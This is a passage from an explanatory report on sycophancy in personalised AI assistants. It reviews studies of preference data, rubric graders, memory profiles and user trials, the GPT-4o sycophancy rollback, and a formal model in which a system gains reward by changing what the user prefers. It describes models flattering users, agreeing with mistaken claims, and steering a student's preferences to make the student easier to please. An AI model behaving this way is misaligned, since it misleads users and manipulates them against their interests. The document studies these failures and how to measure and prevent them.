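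After the researchers adjusted for length, the personalised model still had a significant advantage over the generic one. The pooled model lost more of its lead than the personalised model did, and the penalty for descriptions in the prompt disappeared from people's choices and rankings.

The researchers also had another language model, GPT-5.4, score the conversations for four traits on a scale from 1 to 10. Fine-tuning raised sycophancy by 0.50 points, relationship-seeking (acting like a friend or claiming shared experiences) by 0.63, and specificity (concrete, tailored content) by 0.46. It lowered opinionatedness by 0.11.

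Three of these traits predicted higher ratings when length and the other traits were held constant. Each extra point of specificity went with a rating 4.88 points higher out of 100, compared with 2.25 for sycophancy and 1.11 for relationship-seeking. Opinionatedness made no detectable difference. Multiplying each trait's increase by its effect attributes roughly 2.2 rating points to specificity, 1.1 to sycophancy and 0.7 to relationship-seeking. This calculation is crude because the figures are correlations, but it suggests that useful detail raised ratings more than the two worrying traits combined.

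More ratings of the same kind would not separate the detail from the flattery, because each participant gives one number for both. A person and a model can also reinforce each other's sycophancy. When a person became more sycophantic towards the model, the model tended to become more sycophantic in its next reply, and the model's sycophancy had a weaker effect on the person's.

### A weaker pull in other datasets

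In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) searched three preference datasets, the kind of data developers train on, for examples of people rewarding flattery. The pattern they found was weaker than we would expect if people generally rewarded it.

Because agreement is not always sycophantic, their method first uses an automated grader to label each claim a user makes, for example as valid, invalid, contested or unsupported. The grader then rates the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In a check on 299 examples, it matched the majority human label about 92% of the time.

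The three datasets record different kinds of judgement. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked paid workers to choose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena collects votes from members of the public who compare models on an open website. For Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four replies, in a project designed to capture diverse values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded 41,783 examples that contained at least one claim.

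| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred reply less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| **Gap between more and less, all claims** | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

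In all three datasets, the preferred reply was most often just as agreeable as the alternative. When raters did prefer the more agreeable reply, it was often because the user was right. This makes it hard to argue that raters simply like flattery.

Chatbot Arena is an important exception. Its voters favoured agreement most strongly on invalid moral and interpersonal claims, which might include someone's claim that they were right to read a partner's messages. The gap also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, whereas in HH-RLHF it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9.

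Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute some of the contrast to how each project collected its data. An Arena voter may just pick the reply they like, while a Community Alignment annotator may think harder about values. Choosing a signal therefore also means choosing who gives the feedback and what question they answer. The researchers recommend recruiting more representative raters and, before training on a dataset, checking how often it rewards agreement with claims that need correcting.

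### When a model does the grading

Developers can avoid much of the cost of human feedback by having a language model grade replies against a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether this method can introduce sycophancy even when no one asks for it.

The researchers started with 3,602 values from a catalogue of values that AI systems expressed in real conversations. They picked 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, because these seemed likely to make a grader favour sycophantic replies. Another model, Claude Opus, turned each value into a rubric. The instructions given to Claude Opus did not mention sycophancy, but its rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

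For each value, the researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, once with a rubric that emphasised the value and once with one that favoured its opposite. At each step, the model wrote several replies to the same prompt. The training method, GRPO, rewarded each reply according to how far its grade was above the group's average, divided by the spread of grades. A rubric that slightly favours agreeable replies can therefore affect training whenever the replies differ in how agreeable they are.

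After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for their opposites. The gap had grown steadily from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 2.95, and it was in the same direction for all 20 values. It was largest for supportiveness, at nearly 6 points.

These numbers are modest, and the researchers chose the values to find an effect. A neutral rubric produced a rate of 37.89%, only about two points below the average for the emphasised values. Of 20 values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Still, a team that replaces human raters with a rubric may not have removed the problem, and should test what the rubric rewards when a user is wrong.

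### Why both studies can be right

PRISM-X (Kirk et al.) found that training on people's preferences made models more sycophantic, while the Meta study (Bhattacharjee et al.) found only a weak preference for agreement in the three datasets it examined. The two results are compatible, partly because PRISM-X measured how models behaved after training, whereas the Meta study didn't train a model on its datasets.

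A weak preference can have a larger effect once a model trains on it. In HH-RLHF, excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time. A preference model could improve its predictions by learning that agreement usually wins, and a language model trained on its scores would then be rewarded for agreeing more often. As Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general.

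The studies also used different data and measures. PRISM-X scored conversations for excessive agreement and flattery in general, while the Meta grader first assessed each claim and then whether the reply should have challenged it. Some of what PRISM-X counted as sycophancy might have passed the Meta test. The rise in PRISM-X was half a point on a ten-point scale, which could occur without raters strongly preferring flattery.

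Models may become sycophantic by overgeneralising from cases where they agreed with users who were right. Researchers could test this directly by training models on the same preference data with and without those cases. If removing them reduced sycophancy, that would support this explanation.

### Approval in real conversations

Experiments use short conversations with paid participants, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They used automated classifiers to look for three risks: that a user would come away with false beliefs, hand moral judgements over to Claude, or let it make decisions and write personal messages that did not reflect the user's own values.

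Severe cases were rare, at roughly 1 conversation in 1,300 for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic. Mild cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each risk. Personal subjects were the most affected, with a moderate or severe risk in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 1,300 would still mean about 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs.

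Sharma and colleagues examined how users felt about such conversations using a separate set of 563,612 that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. For each of the three types, the share was higher among conversations with a moderate or severe risk. A system that learned directly from these ratings would have some incentive to produce more such conversations.

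The pattern partly reversed when the conversation contained signs that harm had actually occurred. Approval fell below the baseline when users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and regretted it at once. But users who had taken on false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Asking users again later would catch some harms that an immediate rating misses, but not false beliefs that they still think are true.

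The main categories measure the potential for harm rather than actual harm, and most of the flagged conversations may have ended well. Users choose whether to leave a rating, so the sample probably overrepresents conversations that went very well or very badly. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious reply. Timing could also explain part of the difference, because risky conversations became more common over the period, while the overall share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 75.7% to 83.7% between October 2024 and October 2025.

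Users may also want to defer to the assistant. Anthropic stresses that people usually asked for these replies, with questions such as "what should I do?", and rarely pushed back. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring is not harmful in itself, since people reasonably defer to doctors. In one of their invented test cases, a tired user who has not eaten and has a report due at five o'clock asks the assistant to decide what to do next. One reply orders the user to eat and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives nearly the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. The researchers' grader marked the first reply as disempowering, but it's hard to see what the user would lose by following it.

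That example came from a test of the preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The model gave the blunter reply a much higher score. Across 360 such prompts, however, choosing the replies it scored highest did little to increase or reduce disempowering answers. A preference model trained on broader criteria may therefore avoid the bias in raw clicks without protecting users from disempowering answers.

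### What happened with GPT-4o

The clearest case of this failure in a product is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025, as reposted by a user on OpenAI's forum).

Three days later, OpenAI published a fuller account describing several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including fresher data, better use of memory and the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift. The clicks therefore probably contributed, but the account includes no comparison of the update with and without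 them.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Results on the standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour looked good, but none of the tests that could delay a launch measured sycophancy. Safety tests focused on direct harm by malicious users. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, judging by thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. These mostly measured the same kind of approval that the new reward encouraged, so a model that had learned to please people would be expected to do well in the trial.

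The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who had spent time talking to the model. They said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI followed the positive numbers over these impressions and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledged that no single default personality could suit the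 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

Many users remained attached to GPT-4o and protested when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025. The company brought it back for paying subscribers within days. Users protested again when OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. These users were not asking for the April update, which had been gone for months. Some may have depended on the model in ways that were bad for them, while others may have just found it pleasant or useful for their work. Strong demand for a model does not distinguish between these groups any better than a thumbs-up does.

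### Using the signals together

Clicks and ratings are still worth collecting. As OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and the PRISM-X participants gave a good deal of credit for specific, useful answers. Problems arise when approval outweighs the other rewards in training and also decides whether the model is good enough to release. A builder can guard against this by keeping some measures out of training and using them only as checks, such as how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. If ratings rise while the model does this more often, training on them is probably rewarding the wrong thing. Replies that keep getting longer are another warning sign.

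Simulated users are not a reliable check on personalisation, although their feedback is cheap to collect. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each PRISM-X participant and hold its own conversations, its choices ranked the four models in the same overall order as the real participants' choices. But it identified a person's favourite on a given topic only 32.3% of the time, not much better than the 25% expected by chance. It was also more than six times as likely to rank the first model in its list best as it was to rank the last one best. A simulated student might correctly indicate that students in general like finished answers, but the builder would learn very little about the student who asked for coaching.

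If the assistant has a record of that student's request from week one, it can ask what a later thumbs-down on a hint meant before treating it as a sign that the student wants finished answers. Many users might welcome the question, since PRISM-X participants were more comfortable with systems that learn from explicit feedback than with those that infer preferences silently.

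## Deciding how much to remember about the user

An assistant can ask about the request from week one only if it has stored that request. But stored information can also affect unrelated answers. Suppose the assistant has stored a note that the student is easily discouraged and thinks they are good at balancing equations. The student pastes in a muddled solution and asks whether it is right. Because of the note, the assistant might usefully explain the mistake more gently, or it might wrongly call the solution correct.

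### How a stored note changes an answer

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *PersistBench* that many assistants add all their memories of a user to the prompt at the start of each conversation. The model then draws its reply from P(reply | memories, question) instead of P(reply | question), so memories can affect replies to questions they are not relevant to.

Other systems search the stored memories and add only those that resemble the question. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) found in *OP-Bench* that these searches returned memories even for questions unrelated to anything the user had discussed. The models then gave the memories more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjustment for length. Attention here means the weights a model puts on earlier parts of the text as it writes, which are only a rough guide to what caused an answer.

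The way a system writes its notes can also affect how sycophantic it is. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five models with three memory systems on generated conversations in which users expressed misconceptions. The models were more sycophantic with a memory system than with the plain chat history, and the step that extracts notes from the chat accounted for a substantial part of the increase. This may be because a short note keeps the user's belief but omits the assistant's correction.

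### Tailoring an answer and bending it

*Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment* (Tolety, Mika and colleagues) proposes that when a question has a verifiable answer, only the style of the response should vary between users. A beginner and a chemist can get different explanations of why an equation doesn't balance, but both should hear that it doesn't.

The rule needs an exception for facts about the user. The correct answer to "Can I eat this?" depends on whether the user has a peanut allergy, so an assistant that knows about the allergy should take it into account. The exception doesn't cover the user's opinions, because a solution isn't correct just because the user believes it is.

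Many questions have no verifiable answer, and Tolety and colleagues ask whether agreeing with a user's harmless opinion on them is sycophantic at all. It may help to look at why the assistant changed its answer. An assistant that recommends a different career because the user can't move house is tailoring its advice, but one that does so only because the user already favours that career adds nothing to what the user thought.

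### What profiles do to agreement

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges took their everyday questions to a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini, asking 90 each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten stories about personal conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum and each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" In all ten, the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't so much as suggest that the person was wrong. GPT-4o graded the answers, and in a sample it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

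Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a participant's whole conversation history, and with a memory profile distilled from that history. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
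| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect on sycophancy than the full conversations it came from. The researchers suspect that the instruction to personalise, which they supplied with the profile, mattered more than the profile's contents. The participants' gender and politics made no significant difference, nor did how well the model understood their personality. Three models even became 5 to 15 points more sycophantic after unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the user.

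Political explanations followed a different pattern. Participants rated how closely two models' policy explanations matched their own views. A conversation history made no significant difference by itself, but when the model could infer a participant's views accurately, its explanations moved towards those views by between a quarter and half a point on a four-point scale.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used invented users, which let them change the profile while keeping the question the same. They gave 14 models messages that each encouraged the model to agree with a particular user when it shouldn't.

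| Text placed before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| That user's profile | +6.97 |
| That user's profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.53 |
| That user's profile, then a long maths and science conversation | +2.42 |
| A long personal conversation without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Another user's profile | Little change |
| A long maths and science conversation | −1.45 |

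Giving models the user's own profile raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile had little effect, so the models were responding to what the profile said about the user. But a personal conversation raised agreement even when it came from a different person, so personal talk may make a model more agreeable whoever it is about.

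The user's manner affected how often the models agreed inappropriately more than the profile did. Without any added context, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% for users who seemed open to it. A developer who removed all memory would still have to deal with this effect.

### Advisers and debating partners

A profile can also make a model more willing to challenge the user. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) separate the warmth of an answer from its substance. They tested nine models with and without a randomly chosen description of an invented user, and did not tell the models how to use it. GPT-4o-mini then compared each personalised answer with the generic one. A figure of 50% in the table means the description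 made no difference.

| Task | Personalised answer more validating | Personalised answer hedged more | Effect on substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving personal advice | 65.8% | 70.0% | Accepted the user's framing more in 26.8% of pairs |
| Judging a conflict | 63.8% | 68.3% | Accepted the user's framing more in 50.9% of pairs |
| Debating a topic | Not measured | Not measured | More open to the user's position in 70.4% of pairs |

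A model accepts the user's framing when it answers without questioning the user's assumptions. For example, someone who asks how to stop a partner nagging assumes that the nagging is the problem. When the models gave advice, a personal description made them more likely to question assumptions like this. In debates, it made them more receptive to the user's side. Kelley and Riedl conclude that personalisation makes a model more independent when it acts as an adviser and less independent when it acts as a peer.

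The evidence for this is suggestive, but the two roles involved different tasks and measures. A cleaner test would ask the same model the same question in both roles. The descriptions were also random, so a model that reinterpreted someone's problem in light of their supposed personality may have shown independence but still been wrong. It is also often good for a model to be open to another view in a debate.

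Kelley and Riedl checked whether one model, Qwen3 235B, gave up its position over ten rounds of argument. A profile alone did not make the model significantly more likely to give way. It gave way more often when its opponent argued from personal experience, and in scenarios where a user's immediate preference conflicted with a long-term goal, as the chemistry student's does. A line such as "I've worked nights all week and I can't think" may make a coaching assistant more likely to give way than anything in its memory.

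Jain and colleagues used stories from the same Reddit forum as Kelley and Riedl. They found that profiles changed the verdict, whereas Kelley and Riedl found no consistent effect on whom the models blamed. One plausible explanation is that only Jain and colleagues instructed the models to personalise, although the two studies also used different models and profiles.

### When personalisation goes too far

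Over-personalisation means using personal information where it doesn't help. An assistant that knows a user likes camping might use tent analogies to explain interest rates and then inflation.

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* tested 13 models with no personal information, a profile, retrieved memories, or both. On average, adding both a profile and memories lowered the models' scores for avoiding irrelevant personal details from 100% to 54%, for covering the options useful to the user from 81% to 40%, and for resisting sycophancy from 87% to 25%.

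These large falls come from a partly unfair comparison. A model with no personal information can't bring it up, so the first score was bound to start near 100%. Tailoring can also be meant to narrow the options mentioned, although the researchers counted only options they considered useful to the user. Accuracy on standard test questions, which had the same answer for everyone, fell by at most 4.3%.

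In a further experiment, the researchers reversed the preference stated in a user's profile, and the answer reversed as well in 94.8% of cases. Profiles also lowered resistance to sycophancy more than retrieved memories did, by 2.08 points on a five-point scale compared with 0.56.

Hu and colleagues wrote 1,700 questions to detect irrelevant references, sycophancy and repetition. Adding memory systems to six models lowered their scores by 26.2% to 61.1%, and more elaborate systems tended to do worse. With GPT-4o-mini, a system called MEMOS scored 77.9 on a separate test of remembering the user, compared with 48.7 for a simple search of past conversations. But it scored only 41.9 for avoiding over-personalisation, compared with 56.0 for the simple search and 83.1 for no memory. A developer who picks a memory system by how much it recalls may therefore get one that brings up the past too often.

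The highest failure rates come from PersistBench, in which Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models. Half the models failed on at least 53% of the questions designed to draw out irrelevant memories, and on at least 97% of those designed to draw out sycophancy. However, the researchers used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. Their results show that the weakness is widespread, but provide little evidence of how often ordinary users encounter it.

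PersistBench also includes 100 questions that require the model to use its memories. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on the two kinds of trap, while Claude Opus 4.5 made the best use of helpful memories. Avoiding the traps was only weakly related to using helpful memories well, so a builder has to measure both. If the test included only the traps, a model could pass by ignoring everything it knows about the user.

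### Five days with a personalised assistant

While these tests looked at what models write, Akbulut and colleagues ran a five-day trial to see how people were affected. The 992 participants spent 15 to 20 minutes a day discussing a set topic about relationships, such as personal boundaries or a difficult conversation they needed to have. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to the chatbot with memory, the one with the survey summary, or one with neither.

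The table gives differences from the group without personalisation as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by a measure of how much individual responses vary.

| Outcome | Memory | Intake survey |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Comfort asking a chatbot for advice | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Regret about sharing information or decisions | 0.08 | 0.13 |
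| Willingness to take advice after the first session | **−0.35** | **−0.41** |

Only the differences in bold were statistically significant. Both personalised groups clearly noticed the personalisation, so the null results cannot be explained by participants overlooking it.

On the first day, people were less willing to take advice from a personalised chatbot than from a non-personalised one. Akbulut and colleagues note that this may be due to the instructions on how to personalise, which were the same for the survey version and the version with memory. People may also have found the chatbot's familiarity presumptuous, but the version with memory had nothing to remember yet. Willingness to take advice then rose in all three groups, fastest in the survey group.

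After five days, participants in the trial's memory and unpersonalised groups were less comfortable seeking advice from friends and experts than before, but those in the survey group were not. The survey group's chatbot may have seemed more like a machine with a file on them, and so less like a substitute for a friend. Because everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, it can't show how much of the decline the chatbots caused.

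Some exploratory results suggest that memory increases the AI's influence on users. Participants in the memory group accepted more of the AI's plausible suggestions in a final task (d = 0.17), and the number of personal details they shared grew faster. The researchers did not correct these results for the number of comparisons, so they need testing in another study.

Akbulut and colleagues designed the trial to have at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.30, which researchers usually consider small to moderate. That plan assumed 380 people per group, but they ended up with about 330. The trial could easily have missed smaller effects. For regret in the survey group, the margin of error runs from just below zero to about 0.3, so the result is compatible with either no effect or an increase in regret that would matter across millions of users.

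### Why the tests and the trial seem to disagree

The two kinds of study measured different things. Akbulut and colleagues asked about closeness, regret and advice, but did not report how often the chatbot agreed with people who were wrong. A chatbot could agree with such people more often without making them feel closer to it, and people wrongly told they were right have no obvious reason for regret. The models that Jain and colleagues tested were often sycophantic even without context, so the unpersonalised group may also have had a fairly agreeable chatbot.

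The trial and the model tests also differed in their instructions. In the trial, the researchers told the personalised models to use only relevant details, avoid dwelling on any one of them and not escalate the user's emotions. They had strengthened the last instruction after a pilot in which the chatbot escalated users' emotions. Many of the model tests supplied a profile with no such guidance. Good instructions may prevent some of the harm, but the trial can't confirm this because no group used a personalised chatbot without them.

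The difference in topics probably widened the gap. The model tests concentrated on questions where agreement would be a mistake, while trial participants mostly explored their own relationships, where there was often no clear error to correct. The chatbot also had at most four earlier sessions to remember. A four-week companionship trial that Akbulut and colleagues cite also found that memory had no effect on social and emotional health.

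The studies suggest that profiles and memories can make models agree with users when they shouldn't, at least under test conditions. Nobody has shown that ordinary use of memory for a few days harms people, and the effects of months of slightly more agreeable answers remain unknown.

### What to store and when to leave it out

A builder can start by storing what the user has asked for and the facts that limit what would help them. "Asked for hints, not solutions, on 3 October" is better than "prefers hints" because it shows where the information came from and how old it is. Storing the user's opinions, or guesses about their character, needs more caution. In PersistBench, memories that gave the model an opening to validate the user's identity produced the most sycophantic answers. If the system stores a user's mistaken belief, it should store the correction with it.

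Even apparently harmless facts can affect a model's responses, so careful storage is not enough. In one of Kelley and Riedl's tests, demographic details alone made a model more open to a user who disagreed with it in 83.5% of comparisons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore suggest leaving profiles out when a task calls for factual correction or warranted disagreement. Such tasks include checking a student's solution and judging a quarrel from one person's account.

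An assistant can't reliably make this choice by searching for memories that resemble the question. Hu and colleagues included questions that only sounded as if they were about the user's interests, and the searches returned closely matching memories that misled the models. Filtering or compressing the retrieved memories improved scores by up to 20%, but the larger gains often came with worse recall of things the assistant should have remembered.

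Asking the model to consider first whether it needs the personal information helps with the more superficial problem of irrelevant details. In the hidden-costs study, this raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding such details from 15.6% to 91.0%, but its score for the range of useful options rose only from 30.6% to 38.9%. A model can stop mentioning the profile and still be influenced by it. When the model is checking work, it might be safer to have it reach its verdict without the profile, then use the profile to decide how to explain that verdict.

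### Running the same question with and without the profile

Jain and colleagues suggest comparing an assistant's answers with those it gives without context. A builder can do this before release with a few hundred questions, including some where the user is wrong and some where the memory is needed. Each question should go to the same model in several versions:

- without any personal information
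- with the user's own profile and the product's normal instructions
- with another user's profile
- with the user's profile, but with the relevant opinion reversed
- with neutral text of the same length

Testing the model with another user's profile and with neutral text helps to show whether a change in its answers comes from this user's information or just from having more text. The builder should run each version several times, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. A grader who doesn't know which version is which should then score the substance of the answers separately from their tone.

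Suppose a builder asks 400 questions on which the user is mistaken. Adding the profile turns 48 correct answers into wrongful agreement and fixes 20 that were wrong before. If b answers get worse and c get better out of n, the net change and its standard error are

change = (b − c) / n

standard error = √( b + c − (b − c)² / n ) / n

This gives an increase of 7 percentage points with a standard error of about 2, so the true increase probably lies between 3 and 11 points. With 100 questions and the same proportions, the range would be about −1 to 15, so the builder couldn't tell whether the profile had any effect.

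No study sets an accepted limit for such a change. For questions with a verifiable answer, any reliable increase in wrongful agreement is a reason to withhold the profile from that kind of question, and far fewer cases should be enough when the subject is medicine or money. If reversing the user's opinion reverses a factual answer, that is a fault whatever the average result. On open questions, a different recommendation is acceptable if it rests on a relevant fact about the user, but a missing warning or good option deserves a closer look.

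When the assistant uses the profile, its feedback on the student's muddled solution may be kinder, shorter or pitched at a different level, but it should still point out the same mistake.

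## Deciding which preferences count when they change

An assistant that checks work without consulting the student's profile can tell the student truthfully that a solution is muddled. But the student asked for hints in October and wants finished answers in November, so the assistant still has to decide which request to follow.

### Four reasons why a preference changes

The student's wishes may have changed for at least four reasons, which call for different responses:

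- **A passing mood**, such as tiredness. The assistant can help now without treating the request as a new rule.
- **Growth through learning.** The student can now balance equations alone and wants full solutions to compare with their own work. The assistant should stop giving hints.
- **An outside event**, such as a change of degree. Here too, the assistant should follow the new wish.
- **Induced change**, meaning drift that the system itself has caused. The new wish is weaker evidence of what would serve the student, because the assistant helped to produce it.

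A system that relies only on feedback can't easily tell these cases apart, because the student's ratings look the same in all four. The causes can also combine. For example, a new job may leave the student tired, so the assistant starts supplying answers, and by the time the job ends the student has lost the habit of working alone.

Moods can strongly affect what people prefer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that hunger and arousal make people more or less patient. People also often plan to wait for a better outcome but switch to an immediate reward when the time comes to choose. A student who plans on Sunday to work through Wednesday's problems may sincerely want the answers on Wednesday night.

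Some apparent changes in preference are only noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices within and across sessions. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions gave a different answer to the same question about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult. Some participants seemed to have settled on a simpler rule based on fewer facts. Others' answers varied without a clear pattern, perhaps because of tiredness or inattention.

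Repetition helps to rule out noise. Suppose the student asks for the kind of help they don't really want in 15% of sessions, and these slips are independent. Over five sessions, the chance of at least one slip is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%, but the chance of four or more is only about 0.2%. A run of requests for finished answers therefore probably reflects a real change, but that change could still come from learning, an outside event or the assistant's own influence.

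The pattern of a change can also hint at its cause. *CAPTURE* (2026), a benchmark for personalised assistants, distinguishes abrupt, gradual and recurring drift from a context switch, where two preferences are valid at once in different areas. For example, the student may want coaching in chemistry but finished answers in a compulsory course they dislike. An abrupt change suggests an outside event, and a recurring one suggests a mood. But the assistant most needs to distinguish growth through learning from induced change, and both can be gradual.

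Outside events change what people want, though most events change little. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants described new experiences they had planned. For each one, they rated six preferences it might affect, before the event and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 events, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that movement may have been noise.

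### A model in which the user changes

Researchers usually model a system that makes a series of decisions as a Markov decision process. The model consists of states of the world, actions, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. Because the reward function stays fixed, the model does not account for changes in a user's preferences.

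Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, make the user's reward function part of what changes. Their model has five components:

- **S** is the set of states of the world, such as which homework is due.
- **Θ** is the set of cognitive states the user could be in. A single cognitive state, θ, covers anything that affects the user's evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
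- **A** is the set of actions available to the system.
- **T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)** is the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the user from θ to θ′.
- **R(s, a, s′; θ)** is the score that a user in cognitive state θ would give to that step.

A single action can therefore change both the homework and the student. Different versions of the student can also score the same step differently, and the model doesn't specify whose score counts. A developer has to choose. One natural choice is to add up the scores that the user would give at the time:

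Real-time reward = sum over all steps of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)

Replacing θₜ with θ₀ throughout gives a total based on the user's initial preferences, and replacing it with the last θ gives one based on their final preferences.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of Bob, a user whom a system can expose to conspiracy theories. Bob never wants to see them now, but he would always want to if the system turned him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues call this normative ambiguity, because no policy is best by both his current and his later preferences. Real-time reward scores each exposure by Bob's preferences at the time, so the first scores −100 and each later one +100. A system that maximises this reward will convert Bob if it plans at least three steps ahead.

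### Five sessions with the student

The chemistry student's case has the same structure. Suppose the student initially values a coaching session at 6 and a finished answer at 4. Receiving one finished answer permanently changes these values to 1 for coaching and 9 for finished answers. The numbers are invented and the change is unrealistically sudden, but they make it easy to compare two policies over five sessions.

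| Whose preferences score the sessions | Always answer | Always coach |
|---|---|---|
| The student's current preferences at each session | 4 + 9 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 40 | 5 × 6 = 30 |
| The student's initial preferences | 5 × 4 = 20 | 5 × 6 = 30 |
| The student's final preferences | 5 × 9 = 45 | 5 × 6 = 30 |

Coaching scores 30 on all three measures because it doesn't change the student's preferences. Giving finished answers scores higher when judged by current and final preferences, but only because the first answer changed what the student prefers.

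A system that looked one session ahead would coach, because coaching scores 6 and giving the answers scores 4. If it looked two sessions ahead, it would give the answers, because that scores 13 in total (4 + 9) and coaching twice scores only 12. A longer horizon therefore doesn't by itself protect the student, since the system can gain by disappointing them once if that makes them easier to please afterwards.

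Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for users who have two possible reward functions and can't change back. If the average score after the change can exceed the best average without it, a system that maximises real-time reward will cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

Short horizons are not safe either. A recommender that looks one step ahead will show clickbait because it gets a good reaction now, whereas one that looks further ahead can account for the trust users later lose. The one-session assistant would also stop coaching as soon as a friend sent the student a worked solution, because it would then be serving the later self, who values answers at 9.

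The scores alone don't determine which outcome is better. Suppose the assistant offers a hard problem instead of a finished answer. The student is reluctant at first and scores it at 4, but comes to enjoy such problems, scores later ones at 9 and finds the old coaching dull. The calculation is the same, but most people would now welcome the change. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same mathematics can make influence seem desirable. The legitimacy of the influence depends on facts that the scores leave out, such as whether the student understood what was happening and gained a skill.

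### Eight possible objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might give an AI system whose users' preferences can change. They find that each one either allows undesirable influence on the user or makes the system too cautious to be very useful.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Result for the student | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each step | Answers | Rewards making users easier to please |
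| Final reward | The user's at the end | Answers | Ignores earlier objections to the change |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Coaching | Can lock in bad preferences and block growth |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the user would have had without the system | Coaching, if the student would not have changed | Gives up on helping users improve on that path, and can still allow bad influence |
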